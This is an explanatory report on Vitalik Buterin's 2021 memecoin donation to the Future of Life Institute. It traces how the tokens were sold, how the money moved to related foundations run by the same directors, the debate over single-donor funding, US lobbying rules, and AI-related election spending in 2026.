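# Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute and the debate over single-donor funding of AI policy work

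## How the donated tokens became more than $500 million

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that makes grants and campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a memecoin. Memecoins are cryptocurrencies created around a joke or internet image, with no business or asset behind their price. FLI recorded the gift at about $665 million and ended the year with more than $500 million, making it one of the wealthiest groups in AI policy, though it had only a handful of staff. The sum was not widely known until the political news outlet Politico reported it in March 2024. The gift has since become a test case in a dispute over single-donor funding, in which an organization gets nearly all its money from one person.

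FLI did not sell the tokens for $665 million, though people often repeat the figure as if it had. The difference between that figure and what FLI received helps show how unlikely the windfall was.

### FLI and Buterin before the gift

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the DeepMind researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. Elon Musk soon funded what FLI describes as the world's first academic grant program in AI safety.

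FLI stayed small from 2014 through 2020. Its contributions over those seven years add up to about $13.5 million, according to the Form 990s (public financial returns that US tax-exempt organizations file each year) collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. FLI reported no salaries in any of those years, and it ended 2020 with net assets of $2,360,211. Its revenue that year was only $482,479. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, gave FLI between $100,000 and $250,000 a year in general support from 2017 to 2020. The 2020 grant of $176,000 was equal to more than a third of FLI's revenue that year.

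Buterin is a Russian-Canadian programmer who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain with its own currency, ether. A blockchain is a shared public ledger, and anyone can use Ethereum's to issue and trade tokens. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute introduced Buterin to its readers as a "philanthropic supporter of effective altruism", the movement that tries to direct giving to wherever it does the most good.

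### Tokens that nobody asked for

An anonymous founder using the alias Ryoshi created Shiba Inu in August 2020 and claimed to have given half of all the coins to Buterin. Ryoshi argued in a "woofpaper", a parody of the white papers that usually accompany new cryptocurrencies, that the coin would survive and grow as long as Buterin did not sell, according to *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021). In Buterin's account, retold in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026), the creators sent him the tokens without asking so that they could advertise his ownership and use the association to become the next Dogecoin, the best-known memecoin. Malwa dates the transfer to 2021, but the 2021 report ties it to the coin's creation in August 2020. The makers of two similar coins, Akita Inu and Dogelon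 Mars, also sent Buterin about half their supply.

In the spring of 2021 the price of the Shiba Inu tokens surged, and on paper they were worth more than $1 billion. Buterin expected the bubble to burst and wanted to get out first. By his own account, to access the tokens he phoned his stepmother in Canada and had her read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet and add it to a second 78-digit number that he had carried in his backpack. He then sold what he could for ether and gave $50 million to GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

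On 12 May 2021 Buterin announced that he had transferred more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu, along with other memecoins, to the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund, a grass-roots group buying oxygen and medical supplies during the country's second wave of infections. McGregor and colleagues reported an estimated value of $1.2 billion. The rest of the Shiba Inu he donated, which he remembers as an equal half, went to FLI. The two gifts together were only part of what Ryoshi had sent him, since the Indian fund's share was about a tenth of the coins available.

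FLI had persuaded Buterin with a roadmap that covered all the major existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently cripple its future), as well as work on peace and public reasoning. He has since publicly distanced himself from the strategy FLI adopted instead.

After news of the Indian donation, Shiba Inu fell 33%, which cut the coin's total market value by nearly $4 billion to $7.6 billion. Akita Inu fell 44% and Dogelon Mars 57%. Ether also dropped 10% in the same 24 hours, so the donation did not cause all of the decline. But Ryoshi had counted on Buterin never to sell, and the tokens now belonged to a charity that had to sell them in order to buy anything. Other holders could see that sales were likely. Sandeep Nailwal, who ran the Indian fund, told them not to worry and promised to act responsibly.

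### Market depth, and why Buterin expected $10 million to $25 million

Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, warned at the time that the "real dollar amount is likely much lower" than the headline figure. A headline valuation multiplies the number of tokens by the price of the latest trade, though that trade may have been tiny. Someone selling a large block has to find buyers for all of it, so the proceeds depend on market depth, which is how much of an asset holders can sell before the selling pushes the price down sharply.

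The effect is easy to calculate for a trading pool. On Uniswap, an exchange that runs as software on Ethereum, people trade with a pool of two assets rather than with an individual buyer or seller. Shiba Inu traded there. When one early holder moved $2.78 billion of the coin in November 2021, a blockchain investigator told Fortune (2021) that the owner had bought it on Uniswap about a year before, "for not very much". In the standard design, the pool holds equal values of the two assets, and its software sets the price so that the product of the two quantities stays constant, ignoring fees.

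In a hypothetical pool of 10 million tokens and 4,000 ether, with ether at $2,500, each side is worth $10 million and the listed token price is $1. The product of the two quantities is 10,000,000 × 4,000, or 40 billion. Suppose someone sells the pool another 10 million tokens, worth $10 million at the listed price. The pool now holds 20 million tokens, so it must hold 2,000 ether to keep the product at 40 billion. The seller receives the other 2,000 ether, worth $5 million, which is an average of 50 cents per token. The listed price falls to 25 cents, and any remaining tokens are now valued at that price.

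In general, if the pool holds ether worth *E* and the seller's tokens have a listed value of *L*, the sale brings in

*E* × *L* / (*E* + *L*).

The result never reaches *E*, however large *L* grows, because nobody can take more ether out of a pool than it contains. In the invented pool, tokens listed at $90 million would sell for $9 million, and tokens listed at $990 million for $9.9 million.

This makes Buterin's guess look sensible. Malwa reports that he expected FLI to cash out between $10 million and $25 million, or 1.5% to 4% of FLI's recorded value for the gift, because so little money was available to buy Shiba Inu. If *L* is $665.8 million, the formula gives proceeds in that range for a pool containing roughly $10 million to $26 million of ether. Buterin may not have done this calculation, but anyone who thought of the market as a fixed pool of that size would have reached his answer.

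The amount of money available to buy the tokens was not fixed. The formula describes a single sale into one pool, but a seller can wait for new buyers to bring in more money before selling again, and can use several exchanges at once. Marszalek advised the Indian fund to sell slowly for this reason, and the director of an Indian exchange pointed out that it could sell in parts through large overseas exchanges such as Binance. Demand for a memecoin also rises and falls with public attention, and Buterin's donations had just attracted a lot of it. Both recipients raised far more than Buterin had expected. He recalls that FLI raised roughly $500 million and that the Indian fund raised a similar amount from its half.

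### Booked value and proceeds

The gift's booked value was $665.8 million, the dollar value FLI recorded for the tokens on the day it received them, before selling any. Its proceeds are the dollars FLI obtained by selling the tokens. The tax returns in ProPublica's collection allow a fair estimate of the proceeds because they show how FLI went from $2.4 million at the end of 2020 to $537.1 million a year later.

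| FLI in 2021 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | 2.36 |
| Contributions, at booked value | +670.53 |
| Investment income | +2.56 |
| Loss on sales of assets | −123.56 |
| Expenses | −16.07 |
| Other adjustments (the remainder) | +1.24 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 537.06 |

Buterin's tokens make up all but about $4.7 million of the contributions. FLI recorded a loss of $123.6 million because it had to book the gift at its value on arrival and then sold the tokens for less. Subtracting that loss from the booked value leaves about $542 million, or 81 cents per booked dollar. Buterin's "roughly $500 million", a round number he recalled five years later, is reasonably close to that.

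The $542 million is an estimate. It assumes that FLI had sold every token by December and that the whole loss came from the tokens, but the reported loss covers every asset FLI sold that year, possibly including some bought with the first proceeds. The closing balance is more certain because FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* give the same figure, $537,063,467, as the opening balance for 2022. Not all of it was cash, since FLI lost $150.8 million on investments over the following year.

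An 81% yield is remarkable for a coin this thinly traded. By the formula above, FLI could have got it in a single sale from one pool only if the pool held about $2.9 billion of ether, more than a third of what all Shiba Inu tokens were worth after the May crash. So FLI must have sold gradually, in several places, or privately to large buyers. The annual totals do not show which, or who handled the sales.

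### What the public knew, and when

Buterin's gift to India was major news within a day, but his gift to FLI became public more quietly. About a month after the donations, he discussed them on Lex Fridman's podcast, for the first time in public according to Stockhead's *Buterin recounts 'insanely crazy' Shiba Inu story*. FLI then announced a multi-year, $25 million grants program, which *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) credited to "the generosity of cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and the Shiba Inu community". FLI named its project grants after the coin and its fellowships after Buterin. It promised to pay both in ordinary money but did not disclose the size of the gift.

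Readers of the announcement could easily have taken $25 million for the whole donation. It was less than 4% of the booked value, though it happens to match the top of Buterin's own estimate. FLI may have had an innocent reason for omitting the total, since in June 2021 it perhaps still held many of the tokens and could not know what they would sell for. That reason no longer applied by July 2022, when CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Thanks Shiba Inu Community as Grant Program Begins* (2022) described the gift as part of his Shiba Inu tokens, given to help support doctoral students in AI.

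The full size of the gift first appeared in FLI's Form 990 for 2021, a tax return that charities file the following year. The public copy doesn't have to name donors. People had known since 2021 that Buterin was the donor, but the sum appeared only later, in a tax database, and someone needed a reason to look there to connect the two.

Brendan Bordelon of Politico wrote about the donation in March 2024. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile in the conservative Capital Research Center's database of advocacy groups, lists his article as "The little-known AI group that got $660 million" and cites it for the donation. The figures were more than two years old by then, but FLI had become more prominent in AI policy. In March 2023 it had published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and that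 autumn the US Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, invited it to advise senators on regulation. It had also pressed the European Union to bring general-purpose models under its AI Act. The donation had been a curiosity of the memecoin boom, but critics of the legislation FLI was trying to influence now had a reason to bring it up.

Other accounts of the Politico report emphasize that FLI had very few employees but assets rivaling those of the Brookings Institution, a century-old Washington think tank. Intellispect, another site that republishes tax data, lists four employees at the end of 2021, and FLI's reported salaries and executive pay for that year totaled about $191,000.

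FLI has never denied the gift and named the donor without being required to, but it has been less forthcoming about the amount. Its website for a time described a "large and unconditional donation" from Buterin. The current *Finances* page uses the phrase "major unconditional contribution" and adds that the gift was widely reported. Neither version includes a dollar figure for the gift.

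## Who has controlled the money since 2021

FLI held $537.1 million at the end of 2021 and $11.6 million a year later. Its balance was $1.2 million at the end of 2023, $5.1 million in 2024 and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, $4.3 million in 2025. FLI had given most of the money away, just over half of it to two new organizations led by its own directors. One of these organizations now pays nearly all of FLI's expenses.

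### Where the money went in 2022

The yearly totals below come from FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*, and the split of the grants from the sources discussed after the table.

| FLI in 2022 (rounded) | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | 537.06 |
| Donations, dividends and interest | +4.38 |
| Investment losses | −150.83 |
| Running costs, including its own programs | −6.33 |
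| Grant to the Lightcone Foundation | −162.59 |
| Grant to the Future of Life Foundation | −25.03 |
| Grants to three other US organizations | −4.23 |
| Grants to unnamed recipients (the remainder) | −180.87 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 11.58 |

The investment losses came to 28% of what FLI held in January, in a year when the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell about 19%. According to the tax data at ProPublica, $90.0 million of the losses came from sales of assets. The other $60.8 million was presumably a fall in the value of assets that FLI had not sold.

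Kindora, a database for people looking for funding, lists FLI's American recipients but dates these grants to 2025, a year that FLI began with just $5.1 million. The recipients' own returns show that the two largest date from 2022. The Lightcone Foundation reported receiving $162,587,667 that year, which matches Kindora's figure to the dollar, and the Future of Life Foundation received $25,025,000, according to Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*. Grantable, a similar database, counts five US grants in 2022, and its yearly totals fit only one choice for the other three: $2.95 million to the Improve the News Foundation, $1.1 million to the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance for a biodiversity project, and $161,865 to the Good Ventures Foundation for AI fellowships.

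The five grants add up to $191.8 million. The remaining $180.9 million, a third of what FLI had at the start of the year, cannot be traced to a recipient in this way. US charities must name the American organizations they fund but report foreign grants only by region, so much of the untraced money probably went abroad. One possible recipient is Future of Life Institute Europe, a grantmaker in Geneva that Lightcone listed among its affiliates in 2022. The listing includes no amounts, so the connection is a guess. FLI's *2022 Grants* page covers only "some" of the institutional grants it made that year.

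### The Lightcone Foundation

FLI established the Lightcone Foundation in Nevada in 2022. It is a different organization from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong. Under US tax rules, the foundation is a related organization of FLI, meaning a separate legal body tied to another by common control, such as overlapping boards. The foundation's first tax return, republished by Siviq, lists seven related organizations, including FLI, the Future of Life Foundation and Improve the News.

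Lightcone works as an investment account with a board. In 2022 it had no employees and $100 in cash. FLI's grant included about $112.6 million in publicly traded securities. By December Lightcone held $129.5 million in such securities, $11.6 million in stakes in private companies and $6.5 million in hedge funds. Its net assets were $147.7 million.

Lightcone made one grant that year, putting $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The sponsoring charity owns the money in such a fund and has final legal authority over grants, but it usually follows the contributor's recommendations. Lightcone told the tax authorities that it "closely advises and monitors" the distribution. The community foundation reports the grants from all its accounts together, so outsiders cannot tell which ones Lightcone recommended. Over the next two years, Lightcone gave the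 community foundation another $10.75 million, according to Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*, though perhaps not for the same account.

Kindora also lists $174.4 million, which appears to be Lightcone's total assets, probably at the end of 2024. If so, Lightcone had more than it did two years earlier, despite giving away about $46 million in between. FLI added $6.5 million in 2023, so investment gains must account for most of the growth. The balance may be much lower now, because Lightcone's 2025 grant to FLI was its largest yet.

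### How much FLI depends on Lightcone

In 2024 FLI raised $85,000 from individual and new donors, according to its *Finances* page, and spent $17.4 million. The donations covered about 0.5% of spending, and FLI says on the same page that it paid the rest "out of our endowment".

That endowment was no longer on FLI's books, since FLI had begun the year with $1.2 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 show $21,050,000 in donated investments, most of which FLI sold during the year to raise cash. In its tax return, also on Siviq, FLI reported the same sum as coming from related organizations. FLI identified the donor as Lightcone in its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister), *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Lightcone's unrestricted donation made up about €20.2 million of the €20.3 million that FLI received in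 2024.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's spending | $379.0 million | $16.3 million | $17.4 million | $46.2 million |
| Donations from Lightcone | none | $4.25 million | $21.05 million | $45.2 million |
| All other donations | $21,898 | $624,714 | $86,620 | $36,821 |
| Other donations as a share of spending | under 0.01% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

FLI became more dependent on Lightcone in 2025. Its spending more than doubled while donations from other sources fell by more than half. The auditors noted that a single donor had supplied 99% of its revenue. In 2023, FLI had given Lightcone $6.5 million and received $4.25 million from it.

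Other donors give a tiny share of FLI's money partly because FLI chooses not to seek more from them. It described its fundraising in 2024 as limited and reported none in 2025, so the figures are little guide to how many people would give if asked, though they do show that FLI doesn't need to ask. In 2020, before Buterin's gift, donations barely covered FLI's spending, and it had to persuade its donors again the next year. Today it could lose every donor except Lightcone with little effect on its finances.

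### Who decides

Lightcone began with four directors: Max Tegmark as president, Anthony Aguirre as secretary, Meia Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, and Jaan Tallinn. All four are among FLI's founders and were on its board in 2024, along with Viktoriya Krakovna. Much the same people therefore oversee FLI and decide how much Lightcone gives it. Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark were also the first president and treasurer of the Future of Life Foundation.

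Both organizations disclose that their president and treasurer have a family relationship. Both also report how many of their directors are independent, which on the tax form roughly means having no paid job with the organization or its affiliates and no significant business with them. Lightcone counted one of its four directors as independent in 2022, and FLI counted two of its five in 2024. FLI had paid Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark in 2022, so the independent directors were presumably Tallinn at Lightcone, and Tallinn and Krakovna at FLI.

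In 2022 FLI paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. By 2024 Tegmark's pay of $457,840 came from a related organization instead. In 2025 FLI paid one director $470,826 through its payroll and another $333,185 in consulting fees. According to FLI's 2024 return, a subcommittee of independent directors sets compensation by comparing pay for similar jobs at US nonprofits of similar size.

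Under FLI's conflict-of-interest policy, directors and officers file disclosures every year and the whole board reviews them. The board reported no conflicts for 2024. Lightcone reported none for 2022. ProPublica flags "conflict of interest transactions" in FLI's 2022 return, but that label can cover any reportable dealing with an insider or an insider's relative and does not show wrongdoing.

A policy like this is meant to catch a director who stands to gain personally from a decision. It helps little when the same people run both the organization giving the money and the one receiving it, because the two share a mission and nobody has to profit from the grant. No one outside the group could refuse the grant. Both FLI and Lightcone reported that they have no members, that nobody else can appoint their directors, and that no board decision needs anyone else's approval.

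### The public support test

US law presumes that a charity is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity. The difference matters to FLI because heavy taxes nearly prohibit private foundations from lobbying. Most public charities qualify by showing broad public support. Over a five-year period, at least a third of a charity's support must come from the public, and a gift from any one private donor counts toward that third only up to 2% of total support. A charity that falls short can still qualify with 10% public support if other facts, such as active fundraising and a representative board, also indicate that it is publicly supported.

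A gift the size of Buterin's makes this test almost impossible to pass. FLI's support from 2017 through 2021 came to about $681 million. Only $13.6 million of Buterin's $665.8 million, equal to 2% of that support, could have counted as public. Adding all other donations, about $12.6 million, brings the public total to $26.2 million, or less than 4% of FLI's support.

The regulations let a charity exclude an "unusual grant" from the calculation if the donor is disinterested, the charity's public support attracted the gift, and the gift is both unexpectedly large and big enough to hurt the charity's result on the test. It helps if the donor attached no significant conditions. Buterin's gift looks like a good candidate for exclusion. Without it, FLI's five-year support is about $15 million, and no other private donor counts for more than about $300,000.

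FLI soon had another way to qualify as a public charity. Lightcone's 2022 return shows FLI as a supporting organization, a charity that counts as public because of its ties to another public charity. On Schedule A of its 2024 return, where charities justify their status, FLI named the Future of Life Foundation as the organization it supports and counted all $17.4 million of its spending as that support. A supporting organization does not have to pass a support test of its own, so FLI's Schedule A contains no calculation in which Buterin's gift or Lightcone's money could count against it.

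FLI is a Type II supporting organization, meaning that the same people control both it and the foundation it supports. FLI confirmed that a majority of its directors also make up a majority of the foundation's board. Lightcone has the same status and supports the same foundation. FLI and Lightcone qualify as public charities because of these overlapping boards, though the overlap may look like a lapse in governance.

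The Future of Life Foundation is the remaining organization that must show public support. FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as an affiliate that shares FLI's mission and incubates new organizations. All of its donations in 2022 came from FLI. New charities don't have to pass the public support test on their actual record for their first five years, so 2027 would be the first year that counts for a foundation formed in 2022. By then it may need substantial donations from outside the group.

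### Buterin's break with FLI

FLI calls Buterin's gift unconditional and says it helps to guarantee the institute's independence. Buterin is its largest donor "by far", but FLI says he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. Tallinn, who is also a director, is the only donor FLI acknowledges as having influence over its positions.

On 13 March 2026 Buterin posted a long statement on X to "make clear the record" about his relationship with FLI. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes much of it. He recalled that the roadmap that won him over in 2021 covered biological and nuclear risks as well as AI, and included "pro-epistemics" work, meaning helping people find the truth when others try to mislead them. In his view, FLI had since turned to large-scale political and cultural advocacy about AI, a different plan from the one he had agreed to fund.

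FLI continued to fund some of the rest of the roadmap. It was still paying for university research on the consequences of nuclear war in 2024. From 2021 through 2024, FLI and Lightcone together gave about $16 million to Improve the News, which promotes free access to unbiased news and fits Buterin's description of epistemics well. His complaint is stronger as a criticism of FLI's emphasis and of how it used a sum he had never expected it to have.

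Buterin worried more broadly that large pools of money behind coordinated political action could easily have unintended results and "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". His example was biosafety. He described FLI's main approach as building safeguards into AI models and the machines that synthesize biological material, so that they will not make anything dangerous.

He argued that such safeguards are weak, because users can jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its rules) or fine-tune it (train it further until the rules wear off). In his view, people who rely on these safeguards alone will come to see freely available models as a threat, since anyone who downloads one can remove them. They will call for a ban on open-source AI, and then back one "good-guy" company to dominate the world and keep everyone else from catching up. He wrote that such policies "make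 the rest of the world your enemy".

The first step is hard to dispute, but the later ones depend on the word "alone". A group can favor safeguards as one layer among several, accept that some will fail, and never arrive at a ban. Buterin wrote that the strategy *can* lead to these outcomes, and he acknowledged that this could happen without anyone intending it. He was describing a tendency, which is harder to prove or refute than a specific charge.

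Buterin still shared much of FLI's goal and disagreed mainly about methods. He praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI had recently supported, as a "very good philosophical path forward" because it could unite people around keeping humans in charge and preventing AI from concentrating power.

Buterin could do nothing about the disagreement except publish it. US courts generally do not let a donor sue over how a charity uses an unrestricted gift. State attorneys general can step in when a charity misuses its assets, but advocacy about AI falls well within FLI's stated mission of steering powerful technology away from large-scale risks. FLI had also moved much of the money to Lightcone more than three years before he spoke out.

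Buterin could have attached terms to the gift in 2021. Donors of very large sums often pay in installments, restrict the money to named purposes or ask for a board seat, and any of these would have given him some control over what FLI did next. He may not have thought this was worth the trouble for a gift he expected to bring in far less than it did.

Those terms would also have given Buterin power over FLI's positions, which a donor can misuse. Without them, if he had wanted FLI to go easy on a company he had invested in, he could likewise only have complained on X.

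## What the money pays for and what the law allows

Grants to other organizations were the Future of Life Institute's largest expense in both 2024 and 2025. The table combines the institute's audited 2024 accounts with its 2025 accounts.

| FLI's spending ($ million, rounded) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organizations | 7.26 | 26.72 |
| Payroll | 3.56 | 5.02 |
| Legal and professional fees | 2.03 | 4.37 |
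| Marketing and communications | 1.86 | 5.79 |
| Contracts and awards | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| Travel and events | 0.85 | 1.72 |
| Everything else | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Total | 17.40 | 46.19 |

Grants took 42% of FLI's budget in 2024 and 58% in 2025. Marketing spending grew even faster, over a longer period. In 2023 FLI spent less than $1 million on marketing and $2.6 million on payroll, but in 2025 it spent more on marketing than on payroll. The growth in marketing fits Buterin's complaint about FLI's turn to advocacy, though grants grew by far more in dollars.

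The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) breaks down the same $17.4 million by purpose. Policy research, outreach and advocacy cost $5.3 million, or 31% of the total. The rest went to grantmaking, including contracts and awards ($8.4 million), education and outreach ($2.1 million), and management ($1.6 million).

### Grants to policy and journalism groups

The largest grants that FLI highlighted for 2024 went to research and professional bodies. It approved $1.85 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new nonprofit that promotes research and policy. The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, got $1.5 million for an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear, biological and cyber risks. FLI also gave $294,160 to The Elders, the group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela started, and $109,564 to the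 University of Virginia for research on the economics of advanced AI.

Groups more involved in political debate received much less. Encode, which organizes young people to press for AI regulation, got $250,000 in general support. Tarbell, which trains and funds journalists who cover AI, got $150,000 for reporting on harms from the technology, possibly including lobbying by AI companies. Kindora lists $120,000 for The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, for "advocacy around the EU AI Act", and another $35,000 for its work on AI governance. These four grants total $555,000, less than a third of what FLI approved for the International Association.

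FLI paid its grants to Encode and Tarbell through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and its tax return combines them with funding for The Elders and two other projects in a single entry of $2.47 million. The return shows that FLI supported both groups, but the amount each received appears in the annual report.

### Which campaigns needed a fortune

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their use and had no rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. FLI argued that this left out the most powerful systems. The Act that came into force in August 2024 covers general-purpose models. Developers must document how these models work, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

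FLI describes the Act as a milestone that "we helped shape". This modest claim is probably true, but nobody can say how much difference FLI made. Many groups wanted the same change, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, halfway through the negotiations, gave European lawmakers a good reason to make it. The work was also fairly cheap. According to ProPublica's data, FLI paid its two policy directors a combined total of about $254,000 in 2022. That would have been more than half of FLI's revenue in 2020, so the gift probably helped, but a donation of a few million dollars would have been enough.

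The open letters needed even less money. The 2023 pause letter cost little beyond staff time and a web page. It drew more than 30,000 signatures and worldwide press coverage, but no leading AI company paused. FLI published a prominent letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, a year in which it reported no salaries.

In October 2025 FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until the public strongly supports building such a system and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who have served presidents of opposing parties. A year later the United States still had no such ban, and Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan,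 called for one.

The next campaign accompanied *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Buterin praised. More than 40 organizations have endorsed the declaration, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The advertising reportedly cost $8 million, more than FLI spent on all its marketing in 2025 and almost 17 times its revenue in 2020.

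Organizations can endorse a declaration for free, so a coalition like this does not need advertising to form. The ads were meant to reach the wider public. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the anger over data centers and jobs, which was already turning voters against AI companies that year.

The main US effort by FLI in 2024, for California's SB 1047, also failed despite FLI's funding. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. FLI was giving general support funding to Encode, one of its partners in a campaign against deepfakes that FLI says also helped the bill.

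### What a public charity may do

FLI is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It may not support or oppose candidates for office, or pay anyone else to do so. It may lobby within limits, and it may spend as much as it likes on research, public education and general advocacy.

US tax law defines lobbying narrowly, as attempts to influence specific legislation. Asking a senator to vote for a bill is direct lobbying. An advertisement that takes a side on a bill and urges viewers to call their senators is grassroots lobbying. Telling the public that superintelligence is dangerous is not lobbying, and neither is meeting a regulator to discuss a new rule. The pause letter was addressed to AI companies and governments and backed no particular bill, so it is hard to classify as lobbying. Asking California legislators to pass SB 1047 clearly was lobbying. FLI's work in Brussels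 can also count, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled in 1973 that legislation includes foreign laws.

By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, but Congress never set a numerical limit. Charities that want more certainty can choose the spending test in section 501(h), which sets a lobbying allowance based on their total spending. For FLI's 2024 budget, the allowance works out as follows.

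| Part of FLI's 2024 spending | Rate | Lobbying allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $15,899,051 | 5% | $794,953 |
| Result of the formula | | $1,019,953 |
| Legal maximum | | $1,000,000 |

A charity may spend no more than a quarter of the allowance, or $250,000, on grassroots lobbying. If it exceeds its limits, it pays a 25% tax on the excess. It can lose its tax exemption if its lobbying spending averages more than 50% above the limits over four years.

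A charity's lobbying allowance is capped at $1 million, which the formula reaches when the charity spends $17 million a year. In 2020 FLI could have spent a fifth of its budget on lobbying, about $94,000. It barely reached the cap in 2024. In 2025 the formula alone would have allowed about $2.46 million, but the cap limited FLI to $1 million, or 2.2% of its budget. FLI's spending had grown almost a hundredfold since 2020, while its allowance had grown less than elevenfold.

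FLI and its related charities probably cannot each claim a separate lobbying allowance. The law treats charities as a single organization when overlapping directors can control their decisions on legislation and at least one of the charities has chosen the expenditure test. FLI and the Future of Life Foundation share a majority of their directors.

FLI can support more lobbying through grants, because general support for another charity does not normally count against the donor's lobbying allowance, even if the recipient lobbies. The money for Encode therefore probably did not count. The $120,000 that FLI gave The Future Society specifically for advocacy on the AI Act is more likely to count.

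The $1 million maximum applies only to charities that choose the test. They report that choice and their lobbying costs on Schedule C of Form 990 (IRS, *Political Campaign and Lobbying Activities*, 2024). For other charities, the figure is only a rough guide to what the vaguer standard might allow.

FLI's disclosed federal lobbying is well below that level. Congress.wiki, which compiles lobbying filings, lists the law firm Dentons as FLI's lobbyist and puts the total at about $450,000 through March 2026. That would be less than half the maximum even if FLI had spent it all in one year. But federal disclosure rules, unlike tax law, cover some contacts with executive officials and leave out lobbying of state legislatures, so these filings would not include the SB 1047 campaign. FLI also has entries in the EU's Transparency Register and the German parliament's lobbying register. Both define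 lobbying more broadly than US tax law does, so their figures can't simply be added to the American ones.

### The groups that can spend on elections

Much of the money in US AI politics now goes to organizations with more political freedom than FLI. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby without limit and take part in elections, as long as election work is not its main activity.

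| | Public charity | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | FLI | Public First Action | Leading the Future |
| Election spending | None | Allowed, but not as its main activity | Unlimited |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited | Outside its purpose |
| Donors can deduct gifts from taxable income | Yes | No | No |
| Donors' names are public | No | Usually not | Yes |

Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation and a national AI law that overrides state ones, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By spring 2026, the group and its affiliates said they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

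Public First Action supports stronger AI safeguards and works with three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. It had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The AI company Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July (Anthropic 2026). The group may not use either gift to influence elections, though money reserved for public education can free up other donations for campaigns. FLI, by contrast, refuses donations from AI companies and specifically names Anthropic.

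*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. More than 40% of it went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Estimates of spending in support of Bores range from about $13 million to $19 million, depending on which groups they include. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, then promised to pursue the same AI regulation (Fortune, 2026).

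In other primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won by July, according to CNBC, and two had yet to face voters. But many of those candidates were likely to win anyway, and the general election in November was a harder test.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Groups linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into the South Carolina race for the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. Democrats won control of Congress, so some of those defeats probably had little to do with AI.

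White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The crypto industry supplied about two-thirds of the $250 million, so the result is weaker evidence about AI money than the headline suggests.

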